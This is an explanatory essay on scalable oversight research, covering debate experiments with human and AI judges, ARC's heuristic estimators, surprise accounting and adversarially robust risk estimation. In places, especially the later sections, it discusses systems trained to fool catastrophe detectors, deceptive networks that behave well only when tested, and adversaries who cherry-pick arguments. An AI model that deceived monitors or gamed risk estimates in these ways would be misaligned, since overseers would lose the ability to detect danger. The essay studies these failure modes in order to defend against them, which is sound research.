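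The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy in practice, because it constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. It proves that a good strategy exists, but that strategy still has to be found through training. Even if it is found, the guarantee covers only average payoffs and doesn't ensure that the judge is right on each question.

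### Does this protect against selected evidence?

Prover-estimator debate makes some omissions harder. To prove that a sum is positive, Alice needs subclaims that would together settle the question, such as "the first half adds up to at least 3" and "the second half adds up to at least −2", which cover every term. If she shows only the favourable terms, she has to add a subclaim that the remaining terms don't outweigh them, and Bob can give that subclaim a low probability.

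However, this does not solve the problem in Christiano and colleagues' example. The theorem covers questions for which either answer, if correct, has a checkable proof, even if the proof is too long to write out. A heuristic estimator is meant for questions where perhaps nobody has such a proof, and the series in the example is infinite, so Alice has no finite list of terms to cover. The protocol also only accepts or rejects an answer, while a verifier that rejects a selected argument still needs an estimate.

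Sums whose terms nearly cancel are also fragile in the way the theorem penalizes. Suppose 3,380 of the 10,000 terms in the finite example are 2s and the rest are −1s, for a total of 140. Changing 47 of the 2s, or 1.4 per cent of them, into −1s would make the total negative. So if Alice treated each term as a subclaim, ρ would be about 72 for the claim that the sum is positive, compared with 4 for the drug. Splitting the sum into a few large blocks would reduce the number of subclaims at each level, but claims about the blocks' totals can be just as fragile.

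Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the protocol as an answer to obfuscation and list other problems it leaves open. Human judges may make systematic errors, and debaters may be able to hide information in the subclaims they choose. The protocol also lacks the exchange of argument and counterargument found in the original proposal for AI debate. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues, including Irving, sketched a full safety case, a structured argument that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this sketch "has a lot more holes to fill".

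One suggestion is that future protocols might treat exact and uncertain claims separately. Debaters would submit computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. That would remove fragile chains of proof from the debate, but a debater could still choose which theorems to prove.

### Judges with one adviser and with two

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. An early study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), came close to testing selection directly. Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about a story the judges had not read. Advisers who had read it could argue and reveal short quotations. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time with one adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, and 84 per cent with two opposing advisers.

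More recent experiments use AI advisers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The results for judges who started with mainstream beliefs were:

| Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposing debaters | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| One consultant | 63.4% | 55.9% |
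| One consultant who disagreed with the judge's first view | 65.5% | 52.6% |

These judges would have done better with no advice than with a single consultant. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, while debate brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs the most.

The judge's ability matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time because earlier evidence suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second. The human judges used the debates to correct their judgements, but weaker AI models did not. This is a problem for any plan to replace the human judge with a cheaper, weaker model.

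A different arrangement gave a better result, with debate helping weak judges reward stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared a single consultant with a proposer, who answers a problem, paired with a critic. The experiment also included debates that stopped after the critic's opening statement, to separate the value of a first objection from that of the later exchange. The two findings need not conflict, because a critic responding to a definite answer has a narrower job than a debater defending an assigned side.

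Two advisers may also be unequally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested AI debaters across 145 scenarios and found that they persuaded judges more effectively when arguing for their own beliefs. This helps the judge if the debaters share a correct belief, but if their shared belief is wrong, the side arguing for the truth is at a disadvantage even if both sides get equal turns.

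Most of these experiments don't isolate selection, because an adviser can mislead a judge with false statements as well as with omissions. An opponent who exposes a lie improves the judge's accuracy without correcting any selection. The hidden-story design could isolate selection if advisers could only quote from the story. To recreate Christiano and colleagues' example, an experimenter could choose stories with a few striking passages that favour the wrong answer and many weaker ones that favour the right answer, and limit both sides to the same number of quotations.

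## Can a verifier measure the quality of an argument it was handed?

A verifier with no opposing arguer might try to judge the argument itself. Christiano and colleagues (2024) left open two ways to handle an argument that computes only the positive terms of a sum. The estimator could detect the selection and correct for it, or report the misleading total while a separate measure rates the argument as poor.

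### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

The paper's principle of unpredictable errors might seem to let an estimator make that correction. Iterated estimation, the formal version described earlier, requires that if Π′ is part of Π, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

As in the digit example, this covers only arguments that someone can name in advance. An estimator can expect each of the twenty proofs to leave its estimate unchanged on average, and still end up about 4.4 too high when a proposer always shows the highest digit.

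Before seeing any arguments, a good estimator might even predict that its estimate after seeing whichever proof has the highest digit will exceed the sum, since that later estimate is also a mathematical quantity with a definite value. But it can't use this prediction when the proof arrives, because the proof doesn't show how the proposer chose it.

Christiano and colleagues also propose a more demanding condition, error orthogonality. It requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates:

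Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. If the result were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

This condition doesn't cover selection either, because Π₂ can't contain anything missing from Π. Let Y be the sum of the square-root digits and X the digit of √101, which is 5. With no arguments, the estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. Someone who has seen that X is 5 expects Y to be 90.5, so they estimate the product in the formula as 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 0. The paper places this case outside the condition because the person judging the error knows more than the estimator did. The same is always true of a proposer who has calculated all the digits.

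### Satisfying the formula by decree

Even without a hostile proposer, Christiano and colleagues could not turn the principle into a requirement that satisfied them. One problem is that an estimator could satisfy the equation with a special rule that returns Ẽ(Y, Π′) whenever someone asks it to estimate Ẽ(Y, Π) given Π′. The equation would then hold however the estimator handled other questions. They don't know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to satisfy linearity and respect proofs.

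The formula is also little help to anyone designing an estimator, because even its simplest consequence is about how the estimator handles its own code, which the designer hasn't written yet.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average over many questions. Suppose Y is drawn at random from some family of quantities. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is 0. Equivalently, adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the average squared error. For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3b is right on average, but its error is 2a. The average of 2a × a is 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a would correct it.

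In this version, an argument is a program that the estimator runs on each question, so the estimator sees every step and the proposer could not hide any. Suppose a program proves twenty random digits in order and stops as soon as the estimate of their sum reaches 100. Over many sums, the average estimate is still 90, because the estimates that never reach 100 bring the average down. To raise the average, the proposer would have to hide some of the digits it had calculated.

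### Arguments that overlap

A verifier with several arguments must also avoid counting the same consideration twice. Christiano and colleagues test this on the average product of n random numbers that have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. That average equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the numbers into pairs, and each term is the product of the covariances of its pairs. Four numbers have 3 such pairings, and 20 numbers have about 655 million. Each argument adds up the terms for a set of pairings that has a compact description.

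Suppose two arguments cover equally many pairings, and the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To minimize the average squared error with a linear combination of the two results, the verifier should add them if the arguments have no pairings in common. If the arguments cover exactly the same pairings, it should use the result once. If each shares half its pairings with the other, it should add the results and multiply by ⅔. The estimator therefore needs the amount of overlap as an input.

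Calculating the overlap is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. The proof turns any such formula into two arguments. The first contains one pairing for each assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. The second contains the pairings that make every clause of the formula true. The pairings that appear in both are exactly the formula's solutions, so anyone who could count the overlap could count the solutions. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can combine such arguments accurately, even if it does more than add multiples of them.

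Drawing random pairings from one argument and checking how many belong to the other gives an approximate answer. However, the guaranteed running time becomes enormous when the arguments are nearly identical, as when two huge sets differ by a single pairing. A proposer could easily produce such near-duplicates, and the paper leaves open whether another method would handle them.

### A negative estimate for a positive quantity

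Another test uses the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Every way of choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a set of numbers to multiply together, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A 3 × 3 grid has six products, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate the permanent of a large grid.

The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. The row estimate requires the chosen numbers to be in different rows but ignores their columns. The column estimate does the opposite, and the whole-grid estimate ignores both requirements. The most accurate linear combination for 3 × 3 grids of independent standard normal numbers is about

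0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × whole-grid estimate.

Suppose a grid has a 10 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. The permanent is 0, because every product includes a 0. The row and column estimates are also 0, but the whole-grid estimate is 6 × (10/9)³, or about 8.2. The combination therefore gives about −2.5, although a grid with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

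Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-grid estimate gives the right answer here, and never gives a negative one for a grid of non-negative numbers. Christiano and colleagues find this a natural way to combine the three estimates, but its errors don't average out as accuracy requires. They could make the accurate estimator return some fixed non-negative number for every such grid, but its output would then not depend on any of the three arguments.

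They see a more basic problem in the arbitrary choice of questions over which the errors should average out. They still believe a good estimator, if one exists, would satisfy some version of the principle, but in 2024 they had no version to recommend.

### Scoring an explanation in bits

The remaining option is to let the estimator be misled and use a separate score to identify bad arguments. Christiano and colleagues suggest surprise accounting, which ARC had introduced earlier in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

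The idea grew out of work on proofs about a small neural network. Checking every possible input gives the tightest bound on the network's accuracy, but the proof is very long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent is very short and useless. Between these extremes, proofs that exploit the network's structure give tighter bounds for their length. Surprise accounting makes a similar trade-off for heuristic arguments, but measures both sides of it in bits:

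total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation's total has two parts, and a lower total is better. The first part counts the things that had to work out, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to hold. The second part is how surprising the result is to someone who already knows the explanation.

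ARC illustrates the score with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Four explanations, each adding to the one before, give these scores:

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
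|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

1. **Nothing.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each contributes 1 bit.
2. **The final OR.** This costs 1 bit because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now contributes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.
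3. **The NOT gates.** Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In every later layer, both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, which cost 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but the effect weakens at each layer as long as the AND and OR gates seem random. By the final gate, the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75 per cent to about 78 per cent.
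4. **The AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The seven pairs cost 7 bits. Together with the earlier patterns, they show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

Adding the pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation depends on it. A verifier that scored each observation as it arrived might have discarded this one.

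ARC knows that 23 bits is almost certainly the lowest possible total surprise because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made the bottom half the negation of the top, and joined the two with an OR. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the result. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This could help a verifier who worries that a proposer has left out something important, but only if the verifier knows how the result was produced.

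### Why computed cases score badly

Running the circuit on particular inputs doesn't improve the score. Each computed output adds 1 bit of surprise to the explanation, because it could have been FALSE, and removes 1 bit from the surprise that is left. A table of all 256 outputs therefore scores 256 + 0 = 256 bits, the same total as no explanation. Noticing the final OR gate gives a much better score because that one observation makes every output less surprising.

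The same calculation applies to a sum with cherry-picked terms. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1, and a proposer raises the estimate from 0 to 1,000 by showing 1,000 positive terms. Stating those terms takes 1,000 bits. If the sum really is 1,000, which is ten standard deviations above zero, knowing the terms makes that total only about 72 bits less surprising. The argument therefore takes more bits to state than it saves, even when its conclusion is exactly right. If the sum is really 0, the argument makes the true total about 80 bits more surprising.

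Showing terms from this sum never reduces the overall surprise, whichever terms are selected. The probability of any total is at least the probability that the shown terms have the values they do, multiplied by the probability of the total given those values. In bits, the surprise of the shown terms plus the surprise of the total given those terms is therefore at least the surprise of the total alone.

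But the same reasoning counts against honest computation. A proposer who shows the first 1,000 terms, whatever their signs, also uses 1,000 bits and saves almost none, even though computing terms without selecting them makes the estimate more accurate on average. In this respect, the score penalizes both arguments for listing computed cases, whether or not the cases were selected.

A verifier can detect the selection if the choice of terms also counts against the argument. ARC describes the surprise of an explanation partly in terms of its free parameters, and the choice of which terms to show is one of these. Specifying "the first 1,000 terms" takes only a few bits. Identifying 1,000 positive terms among the first 2,000 takes a list of positions about 2,000 bits long, as many bits as stating all 2,000 signs. The proposer could avoid the list by saying "all the positive terms among the first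 2,000", but then the verifier would know that the others are all −1.

### Can a proposer cheat the score?

Christiano and colleagues say that surprise accounting would not prevent an estimator from being fooled. An estimator that receives the 1,000 positive terms still returns 1,000, however badly the argument scores. They think the score would instead help someone searching for good arguments to give the estimator. ARC similarly planned to search for explanations of neural networks automatically, by adjusting an explanation's free parameters to minimize total surprise. Whoever runs such a search wants a good explanation, whereas a hostile proposer wants a misleading one that scores well enough for the verifier to accept.

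One way to mislead the verifier is to give it a short argument and leave out the arguments that offset it. For twin primes, the argument about even numbers is very short, and it doubles the estimate, moving it further from the corrected figure. If the verifier knew the actual number of twin primes, it could detect the problem from the score, because the argument makes that number more surprising. But the verifier wants an estimate because it doesn't know the number. This problem doesn't arise for ARC's circuit, because everyone already knows that the circuit always outputs TRUE, and only the reason needs explaining.

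A verifier with an open question could estimate the answer by random sampling and then look for the best explanation of what it found. This would work for a circuit that usually outputs TRUE, but not for an event too rare to appear in any sample.

The proposer could also exploit the way the score assigns bits. The final OR gate takes only 1 bit because ARC treats AND and OR as the only two possibilities, and as equally likely. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, so a verifier that treated them all as equally likely would assign the gate 4 bits. If the proposer could choose the code, it could make a single bit stand for a whole list of favourable terms. The verifier therefore has to fix the code before the proposer starts looking for arguments.

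Even then, the proposer can search for a lucky choice that has a short description. Suppose the code includes a million rules, each of which picks out 1,000 terms of the sum without regard to their signs. Naming one takes about 20 bits. The terms picked by a typical rule add up to within about 32 of zero, but those picked by the luckiest rule would add up to around 150. Using that rule, the proposer could move the estimate by about one and a half standard deviations. It could move the estimate by ten standard deviations by listing 1,000 positive terms, so penalizing a choice by the length of its description limits the damage without preventing it.

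### Testing an explanation on other questions

ARC's later work judges explanations differently. In 2025, after shifting its aim to outperforming random sampling, ARC pointed out that an explanation of a network's average output could just state the answer. The estimator could copy that answer and be perfectly accurate without using anything about how the network works. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to work for many randomly drawn questions. The estimator must be at least as accurate, on average over those questions, as random sampling would be with about the same computing time.

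ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide neural networks with random weights. But a random network has no learned structure for a proposer to explain, so this result doesn't test the measure on arguments that someone supplied.

Random questions remove the advantage of cherry-picking. Suppose the proposer shows 1,000 positive terms out of 10,000. The verifier then tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 terms, reverses the term's sign if the coin lands tails, and asks for the new sum. The shown terms are now as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The estimate is typically off by about 95, whether the proposer chose the terms selectively or blindly, compared with 100 if no terms had been shown. Sampling 1,000 terms at random and scaling up their total would typically give an error of about 300.

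The cherry-picked argument therefore passes the test easily. But on the original question it still leads to an estimate of 1,000, when the true sum is probably within 200 of zero. Sampling would have done much better on that question. ARC expects an explanation to work only on questions that nobody has chosen adversarially, but here the proposer chose the terms to suit the one question the verifier wanted answered.

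## What would an adversarially robust estimator have to do?

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and an adversary could choose either one. A proposer could choose the arguments by showing only the favourable terms of a sum. Someone could choose the quantity by designing a dangerous machine so that its estimated risk comes out low. An estimator may be robust to one of these attacks but not the other.

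The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues deals with an adversary who chooses the arguments, whereas ARC's plans from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with one who chooses the quantity being estimated. That quantity is the rate at which an AI system would do something catastrophic, and the adversary is the system itself, after training has pushed its estimated risk down.

Robust statistics, the established field with a similar name, addresses the different problem of keeping estimates accurate when some of the data are false. If someone replaces one number in a list of twenty with a billion, the average becomes useless, but the median hardly moves. It stays within the range of the genuine numbers as long as fewer than half are false. The median doesn't protect against a proposer who shows only the nine highest of the twenty square-root digits. All nine are true, but their median is 6, while the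 median of all twenty is 4. Some robust methods also tolerate the deletion of a small share of the data, but this proposer withholds more than half. A network trained to look safe contains no false data either, because the estimator reads its real weights.

### An argument that later arguments cannot dislodge

Suppose an informal argument gives μ as the estimate of a quantity X, and μ is about right. Christiano and colleagues want the argument to have a formal version π that meets this condition, Equation 1 in their paper:

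Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that contains π.

This is like a two-move game in which an honest arguer puts π into the set and an adversary then adds as many other arguments as it likes. The estimate must still be close to μ, even though the honest arguer gets no reply.

A condition that let the honest arguer speak last would be much easier to satisfy, because an estimator could then side with the longest argument it had received. The paper mentions this rule as a trivial way to ensure that a true statement can always regain some credence. The rule fails Equation 1 because the adversary can always write a longer argument.

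The infinite series whose estimate never settles fails Equation 1 no matter which terms π computes. The sum of a million terms of ±1 satisfies it only if π computes nearly all of them. Equation 1 doesn't limit the length of π, but π is supposed to be a fairly direct translation of an argument that people already find convincing, and a list of a million signs isn't such an argument.

Christiano and colleagues still expect Equation 1 to hold for quantities such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, the known corrections to the twin-prime estimate are the only ones that matter in the long run. An argument that changed the estimate noticeably would contradict that conjecture and astonish number theorists, so it is probably spurious. This provides a way to test estimators without defining "spurious", but the test relies on mathematicians' judgement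 about what nobody has discovered yet.

Another example in the paper shows that further argument can reverse a convincing estimate. It concerns the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. If we treat being a sum of two cubes and being a cube as independent, we expect infinitely many solutions, about three of them with a and b up to a million. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 1. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

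A good estimator would have to accept this correction and reject spurious ones about twin primes. It also couldn't assume that predicted solutions don't exist just because they are sparse. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

An estimator could satisfy Equation 1 for any fixed list of questions by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to test candidates on a large private set of examples. In 2022 they believed every fully specified estimator available would also accept spurious arguments for wrong conclusions.

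### Cumulant propagation

Their best candidate at the time was cumulant propagation, which estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies random inputs. The simplest version passes averages from one gate to the next. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it multiplies 0 by 1 and returns 0. The right answer is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors. A version that also tracks covariances gets this right.

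Cumulants extend the presumption of independence to groups of any size. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of a larger group measures the part of the relationship among its quantities that smaller groups don't account for. The method computes cumulants gate by gate and applies the presumption by treating any cumulant it isn't tracking as 0.

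In this system, an argument is a list of cumulants to track. Several arguments combine into one list, so repeating or reordering them changes nothing. The method meets all the conditions that the 2022 paper sets for a good estimator except respect for proofs, since it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

For example, suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100. Its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and no argument mentions the sixth, so the method treats that as 0 too. The average of X⁴ is then 103 and the average of X⁶ is 1,515. The estimated average of (100X − X³)² is therefore

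10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 in place of 103. Either way, the estimate is impossible.

The proof that a square is never negative is very simple, yet a short list of cumulants is enough to make the method contradict it. An adversary can exploit this, because whoever supplies the arguments decides which cumulants the method leaves at 0.

Christiano and colleagues considered several repairs. Raising negative estimates to 0 violates linearity, at least in its simple form. Ignoring the arguments that cause trouble could lead to ignoring nearly all arguments. A third repair replaces the missing value with the one implied by the least committal distribution that fits the known facts. This worked for the missing covariances in an earlier example, but here no such distribution exists. A variable that is almost always normal and very rarely enormous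 can be made ever less committal while fitting the facts, but its sixth cumulant then grows without limit.

### When the adversary chooses the quantity

Training a system until its estimated risk is low can turn it into an adversary even if nobody intends it. Training reinforces anything that lowers the estimate, including the estimator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 candidate systems are equally dangerous and the estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the candidate with the lowest estimate will look more than a thousand times safer than it is.

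ARC's 2025 plan starts with a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each of the system's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for inputs that set off the detector, and another adjusts the system to set it off less often. ARC points out that a system cleverer than the detector might fool it, and that random testing is far too slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC's work on estimation mainly addresses the slowness.

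In ARC's example, the detector goes off only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understands the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probabilities separately takes about 3 million tests in total, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

The three conditions have to actually be independent, though. If they always occurred together, the system would cause a catastrophe once in a million uses, a trillion times as often. An estimator that just assumed independence would assign both systems the same tiny risk, so training against its estimate would not favor the safer one.

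In 2026 ARC published one researcher's updated account of the plan, though the researcher was not speaking for the whole organisation. The first step is to monitor training and detect structure as it appears in the network. ARC would then convert that structure into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate was acceptably low. According to the account, the estimator must be adversarially robust. In this setting, the adversary chooses the network.

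Inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as training creates it. For example, if the network learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, the recorded advice would include that fact, and the risk estimate would account for it.

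### The matching sampling principle

ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. As ARC stated it in 2025, every network design has an estimator G that works for any setting of the weights θ, provided that G receives a suitable explanation π. The explanation can be at most roughly as long as θ. For any error tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

- **Speed.** G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
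- **Accuracy.** Averaged over randomly drawn questions c, its squared error is at most what that many random samples would give.
- **Mechanism.** G never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has.

If M_θ(c, x) is the network's output for question c and input x, the accuracy requirement is

average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x).

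The third requirement has no formal definition yet. It matters because a deceptive network might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

In another of ARC's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on about 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 tests. If only the first ten bits affect the output, the explanation's purpose is to give G that fact, so that G can run the 1,024 possible cases and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't need to include the 49 per cent figure, because it is an accident that G can find by computing.

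The principle covers weights chosen by an adversary, but it assumes that the explanation comes from the most helpful source possible. ARC doesn't require G to check the explanation. Suppose a training process tries a vast number of random sets of weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. Someone who watched the process could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it, so G would have to rely on the report. ARC says that requiring checkable explanations would multiply the permitted running time by the length of θ, which it doesn't expect to be practical. An estimator could therefore satisfy the principle and still have no protection against a hostile proposer.

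In a "train and explain" version, every training algorithm would have a matching explaining algorithm that observes the training, produces the explanation, and takes about as long to run. If it takes exactly as long, the total computation is double that of training alone.

The average-case form that ARC described in 2026 is weaker. It is the claim that an estimator can match sampling on average over randomly drawn instances, such as networks with random weights, so it covers neither adversary.

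| Requirement | Who chooses the quantity | Who chooses the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Equation 1 (2022) | nobody hostile | an honest arguer chooses one, an adversary the rest |
| Matching sampling principle (2025) | an adversary may choose the weights, but the question is random | the most helpful explainer possible |
| Average-case form (2026) | chance | nobody needs to supply any |

Good average performance over all possible weights is weak evidence of how an estimator will do on the weights that training selects, because those are a tiny and unusual part of the whole. Suppose a network computes ten numbers, each +1 or −1. Nine behave like independent coin flips, and the tenth is the product of those nine. Any nine of the ten are independent, so the cumulant of any group of two to nine is 0. If cumulant propagation tracks groups of up to nine, it estimates the average product of all ten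 as 0, but the product is always 1. A designer could choose weights that produce this arrangement, though random weights hardly ever would. One line of advice, to track the cumulant of all ten, corrects the estimate, but a designer who also supplies the advice can leave that line out.

### What researchers have built so far

The most developed results are for random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply cumulant propagation to simple layered networks with random weights and inputs. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order, so it needs no arguments from a proposer. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they prove that the method can be faster than sampling when the required accuracy is high enough. The advantage grows in proportion to the network's width.

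In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent, while that many samples would usually include no such event.

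*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that compete with sampling on other random problems. ARC has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network against the estimator, adjusting a small network to lower its estimated error in imitating a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimator may have lost accuracy because its guarantees cover random networks, not partly trained ones. They list estimation for trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and think both will probably require access to the training history or the adversary's selection process.

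ARC reported partial progress on one such case in 2025. It studied very wide two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and an adversary may choose the weights of the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. Instead, the explanation supplies coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn these coefficients into an estimate.

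Nobody has yet carried out the rest of the plan, which includes building an estimator that is generally robust to adversarially chosen networks, an algorithm that explains a large network as it trains, and a system trained to be safe by this method. In its 2026 account, ARC says it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag."

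### What is left for the supplied argument to do?

A researcher who had left ARC in January 2025 published a critique of the plan later that year. According to a 2026 reply, ARC used to imagine a single estimator that took a quantity X and an argument π, but now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. A larger m gives the estimator more time to work on X.

If X is random, π can be empty, and more computation improves the estimate. If X is highly structured, like a trained network, π has to include an explanation of the structure, and m accounts for the unstructured details. If an adversary chose X, π may also have to include how the adversary chose it, as it did for the unlucky weights. Supplied arguments therefore matter most for trained and adversarial networks, whose risks ARC most wants to estimate.

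ARC hopes to learn a single explanation during training, meant for typical questions about the network. The frequency of catastrophe isn't a typical question if training has targeted it. Answering it may require extra advice, and the safety of the plan would then depend on that advice being honest and complete.

### Can everything in a network be explained?

The critic's biggest worry was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and a full explanation would require facts about world history. Any explanation based on the network alone has to treat such regularities as brute facts. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be treated as a brute fact, the explanation could miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

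According to the 2026 reply, ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. That includes how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning. ARC allows brute facts, which are accepted without explanation, only about where the inputs come from, and it prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply says ARC could test this approach soon after it can explain networks in computational settings, but it hasn't done so yet.

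ARC's 2026 account gives a related reason to use samples to learn about inputs but not to judge the network. Training has optimized the network to look good, and possibly to fool people, but nobody has optimized nature to do so. ARC notes one exception, data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Robust statistics might help there, because the data would be corrupted.

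A second objection is that the search for good explanations could take too much effort. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The search might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before reaching the part of the network that plans a deception. One defender answered that ordinary training already determines which facts to memorize and which to derive, so a similar process could do the same for explanations. The critic replied that training only has to make the network perform well, whereas the explanation must also reveal deception, even if doing so doesn't help performance.

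The 2026 reply says the new design avoids this problem because the explanation covers all the structure that training put into the network, and the computing budget m absorbs the details that don't matter. Nobody has to decide in advance what is worth explaining, but the design requires a far more complete explanation than anyone has produced for a trained network.

The critic also asked what happens when a system relies on other agents. If an AI guarding a diamond hires people or builds another AI, an explanation might cover only the helper's competence and its desire for the cameras to show a diamond. That would fit both a helper that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. The reply accepts that the plan can't guarantee the safety of AI systems that an aligned system goes on to build.

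Another ARC researcher agreed that several of the objections were serious, including the risk that the estimator's noise would hide very small probabilities. If the true risk is one in a billion and the estimator's typical error is one in a million, we can't use its output to tell that system from one a hundred times as dangerous.

According to the critic, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and the critic's own estimate was much lower. The critic said they were no longer close enough to the research to respond in detail to the 2026 reply. The reply's main claim for the new plan is that it is easier to prove wrong, because if ARC can't explain networks that play chess or run inside a Python interpreter, it won't be able to blame the failure on unexplained facts about the outside world.
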